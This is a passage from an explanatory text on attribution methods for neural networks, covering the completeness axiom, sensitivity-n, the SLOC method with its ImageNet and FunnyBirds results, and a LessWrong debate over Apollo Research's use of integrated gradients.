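With $x_0 = x$, the first term is gradient × input. How much this restricts a method depends on the size of the second term. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ changes by 1 between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The tangent at the input gives scores of $(1, 1)$, so the second term must sum to −1. The tangent at the reference gives $(0, 0)$, so the second term must sum to 1. In both cases, the axioms still allow final scores of $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ or $(0, 1)$.

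Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the remainder for smooth models whose features run from 0 to 1. Let $M$ be the model's largest curvature, measured by the norm of its matrix of second derivatives. Let $L$ be an upper bound on how much the vector of scores can change when the model's outputs change by at most 1. With $d$ features, the remainder's score vector has length at most $LdM/2$.

Completeness makes this bound loose for inputs with many features. If a model's outputs range from −1 to 1, and it returns 1 at the input and −1 at the reference, the attribution scores sum to 2. The vector of $d$ scores then has length at least $2/\sqrt d$, so $L$ is at least $2/\sqrt d$ and the bound is at least $\sqrt d\,M$. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the bound is at least about 388 times the curvature.

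The bound doesn't cover integrated gradients, because no finite $L$ exists for that method. The function $0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$ stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ are 10 and −10. Replacing 1000 with a larger number can make their magnitudes as large as we like. For smooth models, a separate calculation bounds the remainder for integrated gradients by $\sqrt d\,M$.

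Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known faults of gradient × input, such as behaving like an edge detector, may carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms. The theorem supports this only for models that are close to linear.

They keep linearity and drop the other two axioms. Their framework builds a model out of functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 elsewhere, and starts by choosing the feature scores for those functions. In one version, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly. If a two-feature model returns 5 for every input, both features score 5, although neither has any effect.

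### Matching the total for every group

One way to strengthen completeness is to apply it to parts of the input. Ancona and colleagues define sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of every group of $n$ features to sum to the fall in output when those features are set to zero. Completeness with a zero reference is the case where the group contains all the features, and occlusion satisfies the case $n = 1$ by design.

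The study-room classifier from earlier, $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, shows why no method can satisfy every case. With all three objects present:

| Objects removed | Fall in output | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Book | 5 | 3.67 | 5 |
| Desk and lamp | 2 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Book and desk | 5 | 4.33 | 7 |
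| All three | 5 | 5 | 9 |

To match the single removals, the desk and the lamp would have to score 2 each, but removing both lowers the output by only 2. For two features, the difference between the sum of the single-removal effects and the effect of removing both is exactly their interaction effect. In general, $N$ scores would have to satisfy $2^N - 1$ equations, one for each set of features that could be removed. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study all satisfy every equation only if the model is linear. Integrated gradients satisfies them whenever the features don't interact, even if the effect of each feature is nonlinear.

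A method can still come close. For each group size, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random groups of features per input, correlated the groups' summed scores with the actual changes in output, and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs. Occlusion was best for very small groups and got steadily worse as the groups grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better at capturing the joint effect of many features. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlations were nearly perfect, which suggests that the network had learned to add up the effects of separate words. This measure can't test completeness itself, because only one group contains every feature and a correlation needs more than one group.

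### Soft Local Completeness

Weiss Haddad and colleagues turn the same idea into a method, Soft Local Completeness (SLOC). SLOC masks random patches of an image in black and records the model's response, which is the probability of the chosen class minus its probability for an all-black image. It then looks for a map in which the visible pixels' scores sum to the response for as many masks as possible.

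The motivating example is a photograph of an owl, for which the model's response is 0.8. Three masks hide different parts of the background, and the response stays at 0.8 each time. If no score is negative, every hidden part must score zero, and the strip visible in every version must account for the whole 0.8.

Real images rarely allow an exact solution, so SLOC minimises the squared gaps. Let $m$ be a mask with 1 for each visible pixel and 0 for each hidden one, $|m|$ the number of visible pixels, $r_m$ the response and $a$ the map. The main part of the loss, averaged over the set of masks $\mathcal M$, is

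$$\frac{1}{2|\mathcal M|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal M}\frac{1}{|m|}\,(r_m - a \cdot m)^2.$$

Dividing by $|m|$ makes sense because, with only one mask, a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1 closes the gap by spreading it evenly over the visible pixels. Two further terms favour sparse, smooth maps. SLOC typically takes 500 gradient steps, but it needs only the model's outputs, because the responses stay constant while the map changes.

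SLOC gives up the exact total when features interact. We can see this by applying the main part of the loss to our two-feature examples, with each feature visible alone and then both together:

| | Responses: first, second, both | SLOC scores | Sum | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0, 0, 1 | (¼, ¼) | ½ | 1 |
| Small ReLU network | 1, 1, 1 | (¾, ¾) | 1½ | 1 |

Kernel SHAP keeps the total exact by giving the full set infinite weight, which leaves the smaller groups to absorb the error.

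Weiss Haddad and colleagues compared SLOC with other methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. One of their measures is the difference between the areas for adding and removing pixels, which Otsuki and colleagues also used. Higher is better:

| Method | DenseNet201 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| SLOC | 51.4 | 54.0 |
| SLOC, keeping the best map by this measure | 56.4 | 58.0 |
| Learning to Explain (trained masks) | 46.7 | 40.3 |
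| Grad-CAM | 44.9 | not tested |
| Deep Integrated Explanations (hidden layers) | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9 | not tested |

Integrated gradients, the only method in the table with completeness built in, came last on DenseNet201. SLOC has an advantage, though, because it fits the effects of hiding pixels and the test also hides pixels. The method in the second row also selects its map using the measure that the table reports.

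FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images, is a more independent test. The test removes whole body parts from the birds, and the models see such images during training. SLOC still came first, but by less, scoring 0.78 against the runner-up's 0.73 on ResNet50 and 0.88 against 0.87 on a vision transformer. In another test, the maps from Deep Integrated Explanations matched the outlines of objects better than SLOC's did, with an average overlap of 0.66 against 0.56. Weiss Haddad and colleagues reply that a model may rely on only part of an object, so a map that matches its outline better isn't necessarily a better explanation.

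### A disagreement about integrated gradients

*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research on the forum LessWrong, defends integrated gradients for a different purpose. Apollo wanted to measure how strongly units in one layer of a network affect units in the next, to find groups of units that work together. The post lists completeness among four standard axioms and says that only path methods and averages of them satisfy all four. (That claim also needs Non-Decreasing Positivity, the earlier condition that rules out $(17, -16)$.) A fifth axiom then singles out the straight path. It requires that if we rotate a layer's axes so that one points along the activation vector, that axis gets all the credit, because the others are inactive.

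One commenter argued that we don't need completeness, and that there is no sensible way to satisfy it or to divide credit in general, including in decision making. The commenter also saw no reason to care about the derivative at the reference. Integrated gradients uses the whole path, so that point alone has no weight, but the objection has some merit because in the LayerNorm example, 95% of the output's change happened in the first 1% of the path, far from any input the model would normally receive.

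The reply defended completeness as a way to normalise scores, because scores without a bound hardly count as attributions. Both sides said they weren't very confident. Completeness fixes the scale, but it doesn't bound individual scores. For example, the sine function above gets scores of 10 and −10 even on the straight path, although the total change is zero.

Another commenter asked whether it would be faster to reset a unit to its reference value and measure the effect. It would be for one pair of units, since that takes a single run of the model. For every pair between two layers of 1,000 units, the estimates in the discussion imply a million runs, compared with 50,000 forward and backward passes for integrated gradients with 50 steps. This argument is about speed, and would apply equally to a fast method that wasn't complete.

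Apollo Research also describes practical problems with completeness. If each layer's reference is its average activation over the data, the references don't match from one layer to the next, so the scores no longer add up to the next layer's activations. For a single input, the fifth axiom makes the answer trivial, because the important direction is always the direction of the activation vector. The researchers therefore combine scores over a data set by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which stops positive and negative scores from cancelling. They acknowledge that the result isn't complete but found it workable.
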